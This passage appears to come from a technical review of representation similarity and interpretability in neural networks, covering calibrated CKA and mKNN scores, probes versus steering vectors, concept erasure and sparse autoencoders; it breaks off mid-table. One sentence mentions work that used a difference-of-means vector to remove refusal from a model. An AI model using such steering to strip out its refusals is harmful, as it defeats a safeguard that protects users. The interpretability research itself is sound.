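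Shi and colleagues show that two learners can put distances in the same order even though the distances themselves differ. They study contrastive learning, which trains a model to give related inputs more similar representations than unrelated ones. In an idealised model with finitely many inputs, if one common training objective, InfoNCE, gives a squared distance D between two inputs, another, the spectral contrastive loss, gives 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a constant called the temperature. This expression increases with D, so the order of distances is the same under both objectives, but the CKA between the two learners stays below 1. In a simulation of this model with eight inputs, 94 of 96 pairs of learners had the same order of distances after about 17 billion training examples. In ordinary image networks trained on 500,000 images, even the neighbour sets differed in all 64 pairs trained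 on the two objectives.

### Convergence and the correction for chance

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, whatever kind of data they learn from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment, which used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. A vision model represented the images, a language model represented the captions, and each image and its caption were treated as the same input. The score was mKNN with k = 10, taken at the pair of layers where it was highest. More capable language models had higher scores with vision models.

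The overlap is small in absolute terms. It is 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, so they share on average 1.35 of an input's ten neighbours. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours. Shi and colleagues also point out that the idealised learners in the original argument agree on all distances (the last row of the table), whereas the experiment measured neighbour sets (the first row).

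Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how much of the reported similarity would appear between unrelated models. If inputs are paired at random, the expected CKA score is √(r_A r_B)/(m − 1), where m is the number of inputs and r_A and r_B are the models' effective dimensions, which measure how many directions carry most of the variation. With 1,024 inputs and an effective dimension of 100 in both models, the expected score is about 0.10. Wider models can therefore get higher CKA scores by chance. The expected mKNN score is k/(m − 1), which does not depend on the models.

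Depth has a similar effect. Comparing two models with 24 and 32 layers gives 768 scores, and the highest of many chance scores is higher than the average one. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by permutation:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner. Use the same shuffle in all layers, recompute every score and keep the maximum. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
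3. Sort the 201 maxima, including T, and take the value that marks off the top 5%, here the 191st from the bottom. This is the threshold c.
4. Report (T − c)/(1 − c), or zero if this is negative.

If the two models are unrelated and the inputs are exchangeable, the result is positive at most 5% of the time. Perfect similarity still gives 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. After calibration, linear CKA's correlation with the capability ranking of the language models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a distance based on Procrustes alignment, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mKNN it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that compares only small distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on global geometry or even local distances.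 They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues object that the correction can itself remove a trend. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.35 and 0.20. Calibration turns these scores into 0.22 and 0.19, so the order reverses. They found that the threshold for the best pair of layers follows the layers with the largest effective dimension, which need not be the layers where the two models are most similar. In four families of language models, they measured the rank correlation between model size and CKA:

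| Family | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three model families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. Fixing the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, did not change the sign of the calibrated trend in any of the four families. The paper concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

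That conclusion seems right, although the evidence for a global trend is also thin. Shi and colleagues had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. They had also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the sign of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend became negative (−0.88).

Preprocessing matters even more. Huh and colleagues limited unusually large activations before scaling each vector to length 1. With the limit, the BLOOMZ trends at mid depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN; without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, so it depends on the axes, and a rotated copy of an RMSNorm model could get a different score despite having the same outputs.

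### Larger samples

With only 1,024 images, an input's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Koepke and colleagues suspected that models then agree on neighbours partly because nothing closer is available. They kept the original inputs as queries and searched for neighbours among up to 15 million images and captions. In a dense collection, a vision model might reasonably match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might just as reasonably match its caption with one that names the same make.

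In larger collections, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. This is still thousands of times chance, but Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in these collections. The vision–language overlap stayed stable when k was set to 1% of the sample size.

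Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement reported by Gröger and colleagues is really agreement about broad categories, because ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are about 1% of the sample. The trend with capability fits this reading. Among a million inputs, it disappeared when the number of neighbours, k, was 10 and returned when k was 10,000, which is again 1% of the sample.

Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to a change of scale. As the sample grows, the tenth neighbour moves closer, so the test compares shorter distances. They measured mKNN on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs with captions. For vision–language pairs, the median score at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the sets grew. When k was the same share of the sample, scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4%.

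This explains the mechanism but does not contradict the main finding of Koepke and colleagues. A finer scale lowers the overlap only if the models disagree at that scale. In the same experiment, the overlap hardly changed between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds, fell moderately between different vision models, and fell fastest between vision and language models. Researchers should therefore report the share k/m with any mKNN value, and preferably the overlap at several shares.

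Koepke and colleagues also tested whether better captions would close the gap. They described 50,000 ImageNet photographs in up to 500 words each and compared the agreement between vision and language models with the agreement between vision models. Lengthening the captions stopped helping at 100 to 250 words. Vision–language agreement reached 83–92% of the vision–vision level in CKA but 51–58% in RSA. CKA gives most weight to the few directions with the most variation, where the models agree best. RSA was 0.75 on the three directions with the most variation and 0.55 on all directions.

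Their RSA uses ranks, so it would be 1 if vision and language models put distances in the same order and differed only in how they spread them out. An RSA below 1 therefore means that the order differs too. Shi and colleagues reached the same conclusion by fitting the squared distances of one model to those of another. After a straight-line fit, allowing any increasing function explained about 0.1% of the discrepancy or less at the median.

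Newer language models may not continue the original trend. Gröger and colleagues used BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, which date from 2022 and 2023. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 images. Recent models scored higher on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, but their overlap with DINOv2 did not rise as predicted. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain language modelling. Only the language models varied, so the test doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

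An image can have many valid captions, and a caption can fit many images. When Koepke and colleagues added more images per caption or more captions per image, mKNN fell, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. They treat this as a limitation of the score, not as evidence that the models differ.

### Relations with and without distances

mKNN and CKA differ in two respects. mKNN looks at close neighbours and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole sample and uses distances. Finding a trend in one and not in the other doesn't show which difference is responsible. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated the two with four scores. They used mKNN for local relations and the share of common links in the spanning trees for global relations. For each, they then built a version that also requires distances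 to agree.

That version gives every shared neighbour or link a weight between 0 and 1. They first divide all distances in a model by a reference length, the 90th percentile of its distances. If the resulting distances for the pair are d and d′, the weight is

exp(−|log d − log d′| / τ).

With a mismatch of 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and below 0.0001 for τ = 0.01.

You and colleagues used the same 1,024 image–caption pairs, 204 pairs of models and permutation calibration as Gröger and colleagues. Both scores without distances were above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. With distances, the scores fell:

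| Strictness τ | Neighbours, share of score kept | Spanning tree, share of score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

They concluded that relations converge both locally and globally, and that distances converge much less.

The fall in the table is weak evidence for this because a smaller τ lowers the weight of any mismatch, as You et al. acknowledge. If all shared neighbours had the same mismatch, keeping 85.6% at τ = 1 would correspond to distances that differ by about 17%, so they would still agree roughly. The better evidence is that the rise with model size also flattened as the researchers required closer agreement. The flattening was statistically significant at both scales, and the same pattern appeared for videos and text.

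The claim about global relations is less secure, because every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, adding it would create a loop containing a longer link at the same input, and removing the longer link would leave a shorter tree. Shi and colleagues found that links to nearest neighbours made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared, across 136 vision–language pairs with 2,047 inputs. The tree score therefore largely repeats mKNN with k = 1, which would explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between the two scores.

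Nearest-neighbour links make up 88% of the links that models share, but they also make up 84–85% of each tree. The other links are therefore roughly three quarters as likely to be shared, so the 88% does not show that models disagree about them. Overlap among these other links exceeded chance in 93% of model pairs at mid depth and in all pairs at the last layer. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap rises with model size, as the claim of global convergence requires.

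### Why separate training runs can agree

Shi and colleagues also studied why the same neighbours recur when the function does not determine them. Their simplest case is a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. For any invertible V, the pair VE and WV⁻¹ gives the same reconstruction, so the task does not determine how the representation is stretched.

With ordinary gradient descent, each run's representation keeps a stretch that depends on its random starting weights. None of 48 pairs of runs agreed within the chosen tolerances on neighbour sets, distances or CKA, however much data they had. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, separate runs agreed reliably on all three from 4,096 training examples on. As in the recommender models, penalising both sets of weights leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined. Starting from very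 small weights also made runs agree.

Contrary to the team's prediction, neighbour sets agreed in all 96 pairs of runs for image classifiers with a similar linear layer at the end and 250,000 training images, even without weight decay. One possible reason is that the stretches were mild. If a map's largest stretch is κ times its smallest, it can change the ratio of two distances by at most a factor of κ. An input therefore keeps its k nearest neighbours if the (k+1)th is more than κ times as far away as the kth. But the tenth and eleventh neighbours are often almost equally distant, so this argument guaranteed the neighbours of at most 4.7% of inputs.

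### Symmetries in the inputs

Two models can also disagree about neighbours because of a symmetry in the data. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) illustrates this with inputs that are directions on a circle. Four neurons have preferred directions spaced 90° apart, and each responds with ReLU(cos δ), where δ is the angle between the input and the neuron's preferred direction. If all four preferred directions rotate together by any angle, a linear readout still recovers the input exactly, provided its weights rotate too.

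The similarities between the representations of different inputs depend on φ. For inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° with φ = 0, each input activates one neuron, and the four representations are at right angles to each other. With φ = 45°, each input activates two neurons, and the cosine similarity between the representations of adjacent inputs is 0.5.

Nearest neighbours can also change. For inputs at −40°, 0° and 50°, with φ = 0, the cosine between the representations of 0° and −40° is 0.77, and between those of 0° and 50° it is 0.64. With φ = 25°, the first cosine is still 0.77 but the second rises to 0.82, so the nearest neighbour of the input at 0° changes from the input at −40° to the one at 50°.

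This freedom differs from a change of coordinates in the layer. Rotating the preferred directions does not rotate the four-dimensional representation, because ReLU acts in between. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such a symmetry preserves the inner products between all inputs only if it acts on the representation as an orthogonal map. They also trained networks on images with a hidden symmetry of this kind and found that continued training with random gradient noise can make the representation drift, which changes the similarities between inputs but not performance. RSA and CKA use these similarities, so they can show a difference between two networks, or two stages of training, that would not affect performance on any task respecting the symmetry. If the task treats some directions as special, as when images have a correct way up, φ does affect the function and the difference is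 real.

### Ordered quantities inside language models

So far, order has meant the order of distances between inputs. Some properties of text are also ordered, such as how deeply a bracket is nested. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for this order in the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They studied bracket depth, indentation in Python code, row and column in tables, and the size of numbers in powers of ten. They averaged the representations of the tokens that share each value of a property, then counted how many directions account for 90% of the variance between these averages.

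One direction was enough to represent bracket depth and table columns in the middle and later layers of all three models. Indentation needed two or three directions, and the size of numbers needed four or five, with no clear progression along them. Simple probes could read every quantity to some extent. Their accuracy ranged from over 98% for table columns to 53–57% for bracket depth, where guessing would give about 9%.

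A single dominant direction does not by itself show that the averages lie in order along a line, because one outlying average can account for most of the variance even if the others are in no particular order. In Gemma-2-2B, the average for bracket depth 0 points in a different direction from the others, while those for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction by cosine similarity. The probes for bracket depth also reached at least 99% on their training data, so they had learned patterns that did not carry over to new text. The results for table columns don't have this overfitting problem.

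Bassi and Tomar then measured how much attention heads change the arrangement. They computed the distances between the averages in the residual stream, computed them again after applying a head's query matrix, and defined the "twist" as 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. For indentation, the highest twist of any head was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and at most 0.33 in the Gemma models. In Qwen3-4B's high-twist heads, the order of indentation levels along the main direction largely survived (rank correlation of at least 0.77), but the order of numbers by size did not (at most 0.23).

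Twist depends on Euclidean distances between queries. In a head that applies RoPE directly to its queries, the rescaling of queries and keys described earlier would change the twist without changing the output, so part of the difference in twist between architectures may come from how their queries and keys are scaled.

Invertible linear maps preserve straight lines and ratios of lengths along them, so they also preserve the order of values along a line. If the averages for successive table columns lay on a line in sequence, they would still do so after any such map. However, a stretch can raise or lower the share of variance along the first direction.

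## Directions, probes and steering vectors

Researchers often say that a model has a direction for a property when the property varies along a line in the model's representations, but they use the word for two kinds of object. One is a steering vector, a displacement that someone can add to a representation, for example the difference between the average representations of true and false statements. The other is the weights of a linear probe, which turn a representation into a score. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that a probe can measure a concept from the claim that a steering vector can change it. A computer stores both objects as a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the layer, but they transform differently when the coordinates change.

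### Two transformation rules

Suppose a rewrite turns every representation h into Dh. A steering vector v then has to become Dv, because D(h + v) = Dh + Dv. A probe with weights w computes the score w·h. To give every input the same score as before, its weights have to become D⁻ᵀw, where D⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of D:

(D⁻ᵀw)·(Dh) = wᵀD⁻¹Dh = w·h.

The same calculation with v in place of h shows that w·v is invariant too. Adding v raises the probe's score by this amount.

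The readout in the three-point example is a probe with weights (1,1). Let the steering vector be b − a, which is also (1,1), so that adding it to a gives b. The rewrite D = diag(1,4) has the following effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector v = b − a | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Probe weights w | (1, 1) | (1, 1/4) |
| Score of a | 1 | 1 |
| Score of a + v | 3 | 3 |
| w·v | 2 | 2 |
| Angle between w and v | 0° | 62° |

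The probe's weights and the steering vector point in the same direction in the first version but are 62° apart in the second, although both versions compute the same function. An analyst who saw only the first version might conclude that the probe had found the steering vector. Steering with the probe's weights, by adding w to a, raises the score from 1 to 3 in the first version but only to 2.06 in the second.

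The token vectors in the unembedding matrix follow the probe rule because they act as probes on the final representation. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the opposite convention, multiplying token vectors by A and context vectors by A⁻ᵀ.

Yao and colleagues prove that, without a metric, no rule can convert probes into steering vectors consistently in all linear coordinate systems. In two dimensions, if a rule converts the probe w = (1,0) into the vector u, then any change of coordinates D that leaves w unchanged must also leave u unchanged. Any D whose first row is (1,0) leaves w unchanged, and it can stretch the second coordinate by any nonzero factor and add any multiple of the first coordinate to it. Only the zero vector stays the same under all of these maps, so u must be zero. Given a metric M, the vector M⁻¹w transforms as a steering vector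 should, provided that M changes with the coordinates.

The two rules coincide for rotations, because the inverse transpose of an orthogonal map is the map itself. So the cosine between a probe and a steering vector is well defined in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model with the gains absorbed. Lengths still need care, because that stream can also be rescaled uniformly. If the stream doubles, steering vectors double but probe weights halve, so the weights shrink to a quarter of their previous size relative to the activations. According to Yao and colleagues, Li and colleagues handled this by scaling a probe direction to length 1 and multiplying it by the standard deviation of the activations along it.

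### What survives a linear map and what needs a metric

Under the probe rule, every linear probe has a counterpart in the new coordinates that gives each input the same score, and so separates the same classes. In the table below, "yes" means a number stays the same, or a direction or projection changes along with the representations.

| Property | Any invertible linear map | Rotation and uniform scale | Rotation |
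|---|---|---|---|
| Linear separability; best accuracy of any unregularised linear probe | yes | yes | yes |
| Ranking of inputs by a probe that is transformed along | yes | yes | yes |
| Dimension of a subspace; linear relations; parallel differences | yes | yes | yes |
| Right angles between directions; principal components | no | yes | yes |
| Removal of a direction by orthogonal projection | no | yes | yes |
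| Lengths; probes trained with a fixed penalty on their weights | no | no | yes |

Principal components are the directions of greatest variance. In the three-point example, the rewrite multiplies the variance along the second axis by 16, so the first principal component changes from the first axis to the second.

Many probes are trained with a penalty on the sum of their squared weights. For the readout in the example, this sum is 2 before the rewrite and 1.06 afterwards. After the stretch, a smaller weight on the second coordinate has the same effect, so training with the same penalty would generally produce a probe with different scores.

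Even without a penalty, a trained probe may depend on the coordinates. With more dimensions than training examples, many probes usually fit the training labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new inputs varies. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) notes that in that case logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, tends towards the probe with the widest margin between the classes as its penalty goes to zero. That margin is a Euclidean distance, so stretching the space can change which probe has the widest one. The invariant accuracy in the first row of the table is the best that any linear probe can achieve, which a given training procedure may not reach.

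### Class means and linear discriminants

The difference Δ between the average representations of two classes is a displacement, so it becomes DΔ. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) also uses Δ as a probe, scoring each input by Δ·h, and calls this method mass-mean probing. The score is a Euclidean inner product, so a stretch can change how the inputs rank, but a rotation or a uniform scale cannot.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) instead uses the weights w = Σ⁻¹Δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations within the classes. A rewrite turns Σ into DΣDᵀ, so the new weights are

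(DΣDᵀ)⁻¹DΔ = D⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = D⁻ᵀw.

These weights follow the probe rule, and the scores stay the same. For example, let the difference of means be (2,1), let the two coordinates vary independently within each class, and use the inputs a = (1,0) and c = (0,1) from before:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means Δ | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Variances within a class | 4 and 1 | 4 and 16 |
| LDA weights Σ⁻¹Δ | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) |
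| Δ·h for a and c | 2 and 1 | 2 and 16 |
| LDA scores for a and c | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 |

The difference of means ranks a above c before the rewrite but below c afterwards, while LDA ranks c higher both times. *The Geometry of Truth* applies LDA's covariance correction when testing a probe on data similar to the probe's training data. *Quadratic Discriminant Analysis by Projection* (2021) uses similar algebra for classes with different covariances. If the direction follows the probe rule, each class's variance along it and the distance between the projected means do not change.

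LDA needs an invertible Σ, which requires more examples than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer, so they used (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. A stretch changes Σ but not I, so it can again alter the ranking. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, so the direction at least does not depend on rotation or uniform scale. Comparing models requires such a unit, because τ was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

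### Detecting a concept and changing it

The formula gives directions ranging from a strongly covariance-adjusted probe at small λ to the plain difference of means at large λ. Sadeghi and Becker used it to test whether the direction that best detects a concept also steers best. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in the two models just mentioned and in Qwen3.5-9B. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than one without it. They compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

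Probes worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, whereas the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means. In Gemma, the difference of means barely detected truthfulness but still steered it. In a sweep over ten layers, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was, except at an early LLaMA layer where steering with the difference of means failed.

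The size of the gap depends on the prompts. For sentiment, the direction at λ = τ had 76% to 100% of the effect of the difference of means, but only 22% to 54% when the probe and the steering experiment used the same texts. For truthfulness in Gemma, using the same texts made the difference of means the weaker of the two directions, mainly because it lost two thirds of its effect.

A small example shows why a good probe can be a poor steering vector. Suppose two classes differ only in the first coordinate, Δ = (1,0), and the noise in the two coordinates has equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. The LDA weights are then proportional to (1, −0.9), because the probe uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. Adding these weights to a representation would lower the second coordinate, although the classes do not differ in it. Multiplying the LDA weights by the noise covariance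 Σ gives back Δ, so here the metric needed to turn a probe into a steering vector comes from the covariance of the data.

The two rules also matter when someone moves a direction to another model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fitted linear maps between residual streams and used them to transfer probes from a small Pythia model to a larger one, and steering vectors between two sizes of Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker transferred both probes and steering vectors between all pairs of their three models. They fitted a map M from model A to model B on neutral text, and a separate map N from B to A. A steering vector v becomes Mv and a probe w becomes Nᵀw, since N replaces D⁻¹.

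Using the wrong rule can ruin the transfer. Probes transferred into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes under the probe rule, but at most 17% under the steering rule. Differences of means transferred out of Gemma had 62% to 81% of the effect of the target model's own differences of means under the steering rule, but between −13% and 7% under the probe rule. The choice of rule mattered less for other pairs of models. An orthogonal map, for which the two rules are the same, transferred probes about as well as the probe rule in 10 of 12 cases.

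With the right rules, probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance and steering vectors kept 44% to 93%. Sadeghi and Becker interpret this to mean that ways of reading a concept tend to be more consistent across models than ways of changing it. However, the two percentages measure different things, and losses are hard to see when AUROC is close to its maximum of 1. On a scale that corrects for this, probes transferred better than steering vectors in 9 of the 12 cases instead of 11.

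### Removing a direction

To find out whether a model relies on a direction, researchers often remove it from the representations. Orthogonal projection replaces h by

h − v (v·h)/(v·v).

The vector v has two jobs here. It is the displacement to subtract, and it is also the probe that determines how much to subtract. An oblique projection uses a separate probe w for the second job:

h − v (w·h)/(w·v).

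If v and w each transform by their own rule, the result of the oblique projection is multiplied by D, so the rest of the network computes the same output.

In the three-point example, removing v = (1,1) from a = (1,0) by orthogonal projection leaves (0.5, −0.5), and the readout gives 0. After the rewrite, removing (1,4) from (1,0) leaves (0.94, −0.24), and the rewritten readout gives 0.88. An analyst could conclude from the first copy that the output depends entirely on this direction, and from the second that it hardly depends on it. If the projection is instead oblique, with the readout as its probe, the readout gives 0 in both copies.

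*LEACE* (2023) derives the probe from data. It relies on a proof that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average representation. With two classes, any projection that sends Δ to zero makes the averages equal, including the orthogonal one, so the choice of projection only affects what else changes. LEACE uses the projection that changes the representations least on average. For two classes, this means subtracting Δ in proportion to the LDA score, measured from the overall mean.

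The paper proves that this projection is the best for every inner product. A linear change of coordinates has the same effect as a change of inner product, so LEACE performs the same erasure in all linear coordinate systems.

The choice of projection had a large effect in language models. The *LEACE* experiments removed information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the input to every layer. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, an earlier method based on orthogonal projection, raised it to 3.24, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no measurable effect. SAL raised the loss more than LEACE in all seven models tested, so someone using only SAL would have overestimated how much the models rely on parts of speech. SAL also omits LEACE's correction for the mean, which may account for some of the difference.

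A nonlinear probe can still distinguish classes whose means are equal. *MANCE* (2026) points out that the classes can differ in how much they vary along particular directions, so it adds a step that removes the two directions with the largest difference in variance. Stretching the space can change which directions these are, as it does for principal components, so this step depends on the coordinates.

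Adding a direction can also require different assumptions from removing it. Yao and colleagues discuss work by Arditi and colleagues, who used the same difference of means to add refusal to a model's behaviour and to remove it. The vector's length affects the result of adding it but cancels out when the direction is removed by projection.

### Many steering vectors with the same effect

A steering vector and its rewritten version Dv describe the same intervention in two copies of a model. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, study an ambiguity within one fixed model. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the next-token logits with respect to the representation at some layer. Adding αv, where α is the steering strength, changes the logits by approximately αJv. If v₀ is a vector for which Jv₀ = 0, then

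J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. All such vectors v₀ form the null space of J. If it contains anything besides zero, infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent in this sense.

But J depends on the prompt, and a steering vector has to work for many prompts. In a model that ends with an RMSNorm, the logits don't depend on the length of the final stream (up to ε), so J has a null direction for every prompt, but this direction generally varies between prompts. The argument only works if some direction lies in the null spaces for all the prompts. LayerNorm models have one, the all-ones direction. Adding any multiple of it to a steering vector leaves their outputs exactly the same at any steering strength. For RMSNorm models, which include the two that Venkatesh and Kurapath tested, a shared null direction is an assumption.

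Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space by counting the directions in which activations varied over 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 directions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, and treated the rest as having no effect on the output. They report that the rest makes up about 94% of the space in Llama and 86% to 88% in Qwen, but their own counts and widths give 98% and 93% or more. Neither set of percentages measures the null space of J, because directions in which the activations did not vary can still affect the output when someone adds them. The method also cannot find more than 200 directions from 200 prompts. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions without variation coincide with the null space.

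Their behavioural tests covered five traits, including formality and sentiment. They computed each steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added a random vector at right angles to it, and used classifiers to score the trait in the outputs. They compared the scores with and without the random vector using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors, the average d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every model and trait. With 50, it exceeded 0.2 in three of ten cases. In a separate test with several types of prompts, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisier classifiers, but noise that widens the spread of the scores should make d smaller.

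They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the difference in the trait between models steered with each vector stayed small (d < 0.27). This is weak evidence that the vectors are equivalent, because d would also be small if neither vector changed the trait much.

The random vectors changed the logits, which a vector in the null space would not do. When the random vector had the same length as the steering vector, adding it moved the logits 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. This shift was 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the logits under steering and under a random vector used alone. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the shift was the smaller of the two, but a ratio of about 0.71 would follow from the vectors'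 lengths alone, because replacing one vector with another of equal length at right angles to it is a change √2 times as long as adding the second vector to the first.

High dimension can explain the stable trait scores without a large null space. Let g be the gradient of a trait score with respect to the representation, averaged over prompts. A small steering vector v changes the average score by about g·v. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to g, so adding it to v hardly affects the score, even if it changes the logits in many other ways. To first order, a steering experiment on one trait therefore measures only g·v and does not determine the other d − 1 dimensions of v. Because g transforms like a probe, g·v is the same in every linear coordinate system.

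Sadeghi and Becker found that different vectors can have similar effects. The sentiment vectors they transferred from LLaMA and Qwen to Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference-of-means vector, but produced about 70% of its steering effect.

All of this relies on the linear approximation, whose error grows with the square of the steering strength. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that trait scores with and without the random vector stayed close up to a strength of 3. This does not test the approximation directly, since a nonlinear model could also be insensitive to random vectors. Sadeghi and Becker compared measurements with a first-order prediction, which assumed that only the component of a steering vector along the difference of means affects the behaviour. Across 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, so the prediction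 showed fairly well which directions steer better. The predicted sizes were less accurate. For truthfulness in Gemma at λ = τ, the predicted effect was 0.33 times that of the difference of means, while the measured effect was 0.64 times.

A successful steering experiment still establishes that adding this vector, at this layer and strength, causes the measured change in this model's behaviour. The same holds in any rewritten copy if the vector changes along with the representations. Comparing the vector with random ones can show that the effect is more than a reaction to any disturbance. For example, Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. On questions where a model had given a wrong answer that it rarely repeated when asked again, steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random vectors with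 the same effect on neutral text raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

Such an experiment does not establish that the vector is the model's only direction for the concept, or that the model uses this direction without steering. Removing the direction from unsteered activations tests whether the model uses it more directly, although the result can depend on the choice of projection.

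## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called atoms, without labels, whereas probes and differences of means start from a concept that a researcher has chosen. Researchers work out what each atom stands for afterwards, from the inputs that activate it. The atoms depend on the metric in the training objective, as well as on the random seed and the size of the dictionary.

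### What the training objective measures

For a representation h, the autoencoder computes a vector of coefficients z and a reconstruction ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the atoms, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets most coefficients to zero and leaves none negative. A feature is one atom together with the row of W_enc that computes its coefficient. The original version minimises

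‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

where λ sets the price of large coefficients. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients for each input.

The squared error and the sparsity penalty both assume the Euclidean metric, though the penalty does so less obviously. Longer atoms with smaller coefficients give the same reconstruction, as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) also notes, so training could lower the penalty just by lengthening the atoms. The usual recipe prevents this by fixing each atom's Euclidean length at 1. Atom lengths also matter in a TopK autoencoder, because the relative sizes of the coefficients determine which ones are kept. The number of active features doesn't depend on a metric, and neither does the encoder, whose rows work like probes and can compensate for any invertible linear map.

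### Rotating and stretching the activations

If a rotation Q turns every h into Qh, replacing W_dec with QW_dec, b_dec with Qb_dec and W_enc with W_enc Q⁻¹ leaves the coefficients unchanged. The reconstruction becomes Qĥ, and the error keeps its size because ‖Qh − Qĥ‖ = ‖h − ĥ‖. The atoms also keep their length. Every autoencoder for the old activations therefore has a counterpart with the same loss for the new ones, so the best dictionary rotates with the activations and its features fire on the same inputs. A particular training run may still reach a different solution, since Adam's updates depend on the axes.

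*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows that a linear autoencoder reconstructs every input equally well after its coefficients are rotated, even though the rotation may turn (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). Reconstruction alone therefore cannot single out individual features, so the sparsity requirement is needed to do so.

Stretching the activations by D replaces the Euclidean metric with DᵀD for errors, just as it does for cosines. For D = diag(1,4), an error in the second coordinate adds 16 times as much to the squared error as before.

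This can change which features are best. In the three-point example with input a doubled, the representations are (2,0), (2,1) and (0,1). If the autoencoder has two atoms, one active feature per input and no biases, two of the inputs must share an atom.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
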